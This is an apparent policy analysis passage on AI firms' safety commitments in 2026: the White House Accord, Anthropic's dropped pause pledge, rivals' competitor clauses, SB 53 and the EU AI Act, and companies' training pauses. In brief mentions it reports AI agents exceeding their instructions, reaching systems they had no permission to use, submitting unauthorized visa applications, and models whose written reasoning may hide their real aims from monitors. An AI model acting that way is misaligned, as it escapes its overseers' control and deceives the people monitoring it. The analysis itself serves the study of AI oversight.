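These grades depend on the judgment of a small panel chosen by an organization with strong views. Still, OpenAI could well deserve both its 83% and its C+, because a company could keep every promise in the White House pledge without having a plan for controlling very capable AI.

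### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports list under SpaceX. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon had signed pledges in 2023 but did not sign this accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the Accord followed a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments. In the one-page text, the companies that signed it agree to set up four layers of controls and audits. On December 3 they agreed with the White House on dates for each layer.

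| Layer | Its job | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use; keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
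| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. But the Accord has no legal force and no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection".

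#### What supporters and critics think of it

The administration treats the voluntary approach as an advantage. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the time of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the commercial argument that "safety is how trust is earned."

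AI companies' fear of losing customers' trust is a good reason to expect some progress against hacking, but it gives them much less reason to reduce a small chance of extinction.

A better argument for pledges is that companies can adopt them quickly and lawmakers can copy whatever works. Several people made this argument to Transformer about the 2023 pledge, and the new Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Internal controls and outside auditors already appear in draft state and federal rules.

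Critics mainly object that letting the industry police itself is, in the title of a 2026 Common Dreams article, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*. Safety advocates object that "morally binding" does not mean enforceable. Even Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the Accord only "a start". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, before the Accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

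#### Is it better than the 2023 pledge?

The Accord clearly improves on the 2023 pledge in one respect, because it provides for an outside auditor. Wang and colleagues' main criticism of that pledge was that nobody had arranged to check whether companies kept it. The Accord's dates also help, since "Hire an external auditor by December 31" is much easier to check than "protect children". A company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might also be breaking the law against deceptive claims.

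But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The four layers don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so the public could learn that every company has an auditor without learning whether the controls work. The auditor also checks whether controls work as intended but doesn't decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company could have excellent monitoring, know fairly well how dangerous its model was, and launch it anyway.

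Judging by the evidence from 2023, companies will probably find it easy to form teams and announce plans, especially if they have had safety teams for years. They would find it much harder to follow an auditor's recommendation to delay a model when a competitor is about to launch one.

#### What has happened since the signing?

The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One member is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

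The task force also took up its first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they had no new rule to back up the warning.

By early December, the companies had agreed on when to start safety checks, but the first deadline was still weeks away. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), argues that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair, since the September text had no dates. But some of the wording is still cautious. The companies only "will aim" to have their board committees meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*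 (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The government could make ignoring the Accord expensive if it wanted to, as its June directive against Anthropic showed, so a company that ignores the Accord takes some risk even though the text contains no penalty. The size of that risk depends on how willing this administration is to act against the companies that signed. Trump wants them to police themselves and has promised not to "stifle" AI. He also has political ties to some of them. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the Accord for the company, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI will be treated leniently, but a company deciding whether to keep an expensive promise might reasonably expect some leniency.

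## What became of promises to stop at a danger line?

The companies that signed the White House pledge agreed to test their models, but not to hold back any that did badly. A frontier safety framework can add that commitment. In its original form, a company names a danger line in advance and promises to stop there until it has the right safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026 another 11 companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review for the research group GovAI. Anthropic's policy is also the best test of whether such a promise lasts, because Anthropic has since dropped the promise to stop.

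### How does a framework work?

The original design has four steps. Anthropic's line for chemical and biological weapons is a good example.

1. The company names a dangerous ability. Here it is the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Testers check whether new models have that ability.
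3. If a model has it, or the testers can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. Filters called *classifiers* scan questions and answers for dangerous material, and security staff make the model's weights harder to steal.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company waits. It doesn't release the model, and it may have to stop training a stronger one.

Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. It grouped the safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In May 2025 it moved some models up to ASL-3, because they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge and it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous nine months later, so it remained unclear whether the models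 had crossed the danger line. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

The policy did change the company's behavior. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for weapons-related uses better than they would have without the policy. Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products, business partners had to run them too, and staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. This restraint was real but modest. Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable, and it never had to take the fourth step.

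### How did the pause pledge disappear?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still ruled out training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

Williams and Freund trace the exception to the first version of Anthropic's policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably, so that it could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to cross one of the danger lines without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic could also amend the policy at any time, so a pause would have lasted only until the board changed the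 rule.

Anthropic also adjusted a standard shortly before it had to meet it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on May 14, 2025, in the same month that ASL-3 took effect, the company decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that few employees could manage such a theft and that outsiders with a good jailbreak were the greater danger. That reasoning may well be correct. Karnofsky recalls that some people had believed the goal was to stop even those insiders, and he thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available.

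Version 3.0 followed on February 24, 2026. Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently in July, without restoring the old duty.

| | Old policy (version 2.2) | New policy (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | To keep existing safeguards, publish safety goals, and explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks |
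| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, by implication | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stricter standards in the first place |
| Protecting models from foreign governments' hackers | Required at a later danger line | Recommended to the whole industry |

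Anthropic offers two new documents in exchange. One, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals such as research into unusually strong security and central records of all important AI development work. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets these goals, but they are "not hard commitments".

The *Risk Report*, which appears every three to six months, covers Anthropic's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In it, the company must estimate the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. If its argument relies heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

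These reports can be candid. The August 2026 edition covered, among other things, a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. But Anthropic could now report that a model is very dangerous and release it anyway without breaking its promise.

Outside review is required only if a model crosses the highest danger line *and* Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust can also ask for a review. Williams and Freund complain that without outside review, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

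### When must Anthropic stop now?

The remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to *highly capable* models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
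- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

None of this requires a company to delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor. Yet the models of competition predict the most danger in such a race, which also gives a company the most reason to cut safety work.

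The second duty resembles the conditional commitment that can keep two selfish companies at a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the companies in that model can see each other's progress, while Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its judgment.

The default when companies don't know what their competitors are doing is therefore crucial, and Anthropic's new policy reverses it. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Suppose three companies would each accept strict safeguards if the others did, but can't verify what the others are doing. All three would start out strict under the old kind of rule but lax under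 the new kind.

Anthropic has also moved the line itself. Under version 3.0, a model would have counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised this test in April 2026 and again in July. The latest version excludes a case in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress run out and the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace doesn't qualify. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". I see no reason to doubt either statement, but Anthropic keeps revising the threshold at which it will have to delay.

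### Why did Anthropic drop the pledge?

Anthropic's official reason is the replacement argument. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

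Anthropic also could not put the strictest safeguards in place. Its old policy implied that it would eventually have to protect its models from state-backed hackers. The research organization RAND considers the highest level of such security "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would see the danger by then and intervene, but they moved slowly.

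Karnofsky also argues that if admitting a model has crossed a line triggers a ruinous pause, the people who assess the model will feel pressure to find that it hasn't, so the promise can make the company less honest. Rigid rules may also push staff to satisfy the wording of a safeguard at the expense of more useful work. He worries that concentrating on preventing the theft of models led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security.

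He also doubts that a pause by one company would scare the world into acting. As long as the evidence is ambiguous, outsiders might see the pause as a false alarm. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in some future emergency, but he doesn't want Anthropic bound to one in advance.

Karnofsky's employer, Anthropic, blames a "collective action problem", in which each company would be careful if the others were. Karnofsky himself doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and considers it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic is right about the problem, it should be campaigning much harder for rules that bind everyone.

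### Was the old promise ever a constraint?

Critics reply that a promise dropped when it starts to bind was never a constraint. Their best evidence comes from Karnofsky's own account. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next danger lines within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it could force such a delay.

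People had relied on Anthropic's policy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy, unlike vaguer promises the company might have made, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold it to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but regrets that people treat the old text as a "sacred cow". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

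Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they also point out that, had Anthropic kept the pledge, releasing a model in breach of it would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, and a pause would have been a convincing signal of danger. A Risk Report that admits to a high risk is unlikely to have the same effect.

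The critics are mostly right about the pause but wrong about the rest of the policy. The policy got Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected, and the burden was manageable. The commitment to pause gave way when keeping it might have delayed the company by years. This is roughly what one would expect from the incentives, and Karnofsky doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

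#### The statement of November 2026

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center cited the dropped commitments to pause in its announcement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

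The word "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which Anthropic announced on its website and Karnofsky defended at length. It fits the change on insiders somewhat better, though that change is in the changelog too. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, but in 2025 it endorsed a later California bill that became law.

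Karnofsky had answered the charge about pledges nine months earlier, when he asked people to judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that any loosening is dishonorable. Anthropic can also point out that it kept its existing safeguards, and that on November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) although no clause required it to. Neither point answers the main accusation that a company shouldn't sell itself as the safe one while it races towards the thing it warns about.

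### What if a rival moves first?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its safeguards depend on competitors. A clause it added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

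Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them. It warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what the others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, in more detail.

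| | What lets the company do less? | What must it do in return? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce the change, and stay safer than that rival |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other companies don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It lacks strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, and has no clear lead | Publish its reasoning; get approval from the board and the trust if rivals' risks are a major part of it |

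These clauses make sense for some dangers. If one company's model will explain to anyone how to make a pathogen, a terrorist will use that model, and other companies' filters will protect hardly anyone. Keeping those filters would annoy honest biologists for little benefit.

Loss of control is different, because the risk that a careless rival's system will escape doesn't make it any safer for a second company's system to escape. Each badly controlled system adds another chance of disaster. Suppose a careless company creates a 5% risk of extinction, and five others each consider relaxing their safeguards, which would add half a percentage point apiece. Each can call its own contribution small beside the 5%, but if all five do it, the risk rises to about 7.5%. At the prices in the worked example, each half point is an expected loss of $40 trillion.

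OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still keep its promise to remain safer than a careless rival. If safeguards were scored out of ten and the rival scored two, OpenAI could fall from nine to three. The next company could then cite both OpenAI and the rival to justify weakening its own. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a similar "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages further loosening.

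The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and all gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. This shows that several companies can abandon similar restrictions within about two years. It is only weak evidence about danger lines, because the companies may have been responding to the same wealthy customer more than to each other.

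### Can the law make companies keep their word?

Three laws now turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models that pose a systemic risk. Any model trained with a very large amount of computing power falls into this category unless its maker can show otherwise. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

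| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model. Signatories of the Code also write a framework and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable |
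| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |

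The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without the ban that was much closer to California's.

These laws have a great advantage over lawsuits for damages, because a regulator can fine a company for breaking its framework before anyone is hurt. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. But the American fines are tiny compared with these companies' revenue. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $400 billion, or $1 million in less than a minute and a half. The European maximum would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $12 billion for Alphabet.

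In the worked example, a company stands to gain $50 billion by launching early and would accept an extinction risk of up to 5%. If it were sure to be fined $1 million for launching, that limit would fall to 4.9999%. If the company had Alphabet's revenue and were sure to receive a European fine of $12 billion, the limit would fall to 3.8%. Executives would notice a fine that large, but the limit would still be about 300 times too high for everyone else.

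A company can also benefit from vague wording in its own framework, because it can dispute what the framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that the framework required protections against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that its wording had been ambiguous, and that those protections were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

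### May a company simply rewrite its framework?

California law largely allows a company to weaken or drop its promise to stop. SB 53 requires the company to describe its danger lines and safeguards in a framework, but doesn't set how strict they must be. If the company makes a material change, it has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and neither needs the state's approval. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it published the new policy and explained it, which would have satisfied this law.

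The pledge may not have been in the document that the law enforces. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will handle differing legal requirements elsewhere. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, with a weaker promise about outside testers. A company can therefore keep ambitious promises out of its compliance document if it doesn't want a state to enforce them. It can later change its mind about those promises, but it can't lie in them, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

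Rewriting a safety framework is harder in Europe. A company that signed the Code has to send the Commission its updated framework and explain the changes. More importantly, the AI Act itself requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if it removes a safeguard from its framework. The company still proposes what counts as an acceptable risk, but the Commission can disagree and demand further safeguards. If necessary, it can restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. For a company with a popular product, that could cost far more than the fine.

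The Commission's power is weakest over a model that never reaches the market. A company could use such a model inside its American laboratories to design the next one, the situation that worries many AI researchers most. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't require them to stop.

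## Have AI companies given up speed or revenue for safety?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of the work their businesses depend on and gave safety as the reason. Neither said that a law or outside agreement required it. A company can say it is "pausing" when it postpones one job and continues all its other work, so the details of each case matter.

The table lists these delays and two related cases. Anthropic kept a powerful model from the public in April, and the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made its model worse at hacking.

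| Decision (2026) | What the company gave up | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Mythos | About two months | Partly that the model was too good at hacking |
| OpenAI, August | A late stage of training for models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | A security incident, and a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Selling shares to the public in 2026 | At least until 2027 | Concerns about AI safety |
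| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | AI agents had exceeded their instructions |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | At most seven weeks, until a successor was ready | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| Moonshot, October | Some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | Permanently | To limit misuse |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
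| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough |
| Anthropic, November | Using each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model, as an experiment | To limit the speed at which AI improves AI |

### What did OpenAI's pauses involve?

The August pause affected *reinforcement learning*, a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller experiments to gather evidence that the model would behave well. OpenAI did this because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model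 called Astra might deserve a Critical rating for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. In all the incidents behind OpenAI's pauses, AI models reached systems or parts of the internet they had no permission to use.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It did give one for its automated monitors, which now check far more of its training and testing and add roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost of the extra computing on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Because this expense continues after training restarts, it may well end up larger than the cost of the pause.

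It is less certain how much the monitoring improves safety. It relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Fortune (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI may have added enough safeguards in those weeks, but the shortage suggests that pausing costs less than it seems to, since chips that aren't training a model can often serve paying customers.

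The next pause, from September 20 to October 1, was broader and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It announced the restart on October 23 and had by then barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Someone still has to decide to give that order, and under the August rules staff had up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was a false alarm.

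OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is OpenAI's clearest sacrifice of the year, because the company chose to delay selling a new product. The delay was short, though. On November 17 the research group Epoch AI published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about seven weeks for something better.

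#### The share offering

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and he linked the delay to safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Anthropic's record sale two months later gives some idea of how much money a rival could raise in the meantime. But OpenAI did not permanently give up the money from its own offering, because it still owns the shares it would have sold and may get a better price for them later.

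Staying private could help safety a little, because directors who want to delay a model won't have to worry about the next day's share price. But a private company doesn't have to publish a prospectus like the one in which Anthropic disclosed its models' unauthorized access. Postponing a share sale also doesn't slow model development unless the company runs short of money. Of the decisions in the table, this one has the weakest connection to extinction-scale risk.

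### What did Anthropic give up?

In August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down and did not follow OpenAI's example. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage of the announcement. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, the delay put half of it at risk.

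The company is also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it had already moved dozens. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so this may slow Anthropic more than the delay does. The reassignment is also harder to fake than the delay, because the researchers can tell people if the company quietly moves them back.

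Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pretraining delay is a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would need its computers for their later training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. Anthropic has recently accepted *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with access like an employee's, from organizations including METR, SecureBio and Accenture. They should be able to find out whether the schedule changed. The public would learn a good deal if they were free to publish the answer.

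The hold on new releases is a separate decision that affects models Anthropic could otherwise be selling, whereas the model whose pretraining it postponed doesn't exist yet. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Limits on internal use matter because recursive self-improvement can happen inside a company that has released nothing.

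Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market next opened, Nolan reports. That added about $90 billion to the company's value if it was still worth $1.3 trillion, as it was at the close of its first day of trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the fear that shareholders will punish any company that slows down, though they may have expected the delay to make very little difference.

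### How much does a six-week delay slow AI down?

The AI Futures Project thinks the pretraining delay makes very little difference to speed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figure comes from the group's mathematical model of AI progress, which it uses to estimate how long a given restriction would delay a given level of AI ability.

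The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while continuing its research. Staff can use existing models to look for better methods during the six weeks, then apply those methods when the run starts in January. On Lifland's figures, every 17 days of postponement produce only about one day of lasting delay.

Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The result also depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which the group thinks is a great deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and concludes that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027. If large training runs matter more, and day-to-day research less, than the group assumes, six weeks also has a larger effect.

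The 14-day wait could slow AI more than the six-week delay, because it applies again to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI took over more and more of its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates assume a lasting rule, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

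A delay that barely slows a company costs it little. In the earlier worked example, a company that waits a year loses $50 billion. At that rate, being set back six weeks would cost nearly $6 billion, and being set back three days about $400 million. It is therefore hard to reconcile Amodei's argument that the sacrifice is very substantial with Lifland's finding that it amounts to a few days. However, Anthropic could lose customers to a rival in January even if its long-run progress barely suffers.

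However, counting the days leaves out some of what the delay could do for safety. Anthropic said it wanted the time to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned, and that work could prevent a disaster even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. At the prices in the worked example, reducing the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $80 billion. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether six weeks of extra work will reduce the risk that much, and its staff may not know either.

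### Models that companies withheld or weakened

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept it and similar models from the general public, partly because it considered Mythos too good at getting past cybersecurity defenses. In June it released one of these models, Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic said Fable 5 was more capable than any model it had previously made generally available (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web counts the release as one of several reversals Anthropic made within six months, along with weakening its safety pledge and calling for the industry to slow down.

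In Anthropic's defense, it never promised to withhold such models forever, and two months of safety work may have made Fable 5 much less dangerous than Mythos would have been in April. But three days after the release, the export-control directive of June 12 led Anthropic to take both models offline for every user, within hours of a report from Amazon to the Commerce Department. Anthropic restored them on July 1, after negotiations in Washington and with a new filter against the jailbreak that Amazon had found, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). The order lasted 19 days, much less than the two months Anthropic had waited voluntarily, but it took away a product that customers were already using and led to a specific improvement.

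Moonshot made a different kind of sacrifice by limiting its own model's hacking ability. The Next Web reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

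The lost points are easier to evaluate than a delay of unknown cost, and the restriction doesn't end after six weeks. The restriction may matter more for Moonshot than it would for OpenAI, because Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter later, but Moonshot can't recall the copies others have downloaded. Those users can also train the model further, perhaps on the material Moonshot left out. Even with the restriction, the model scores 81% and is much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

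### Signs that speed still came first

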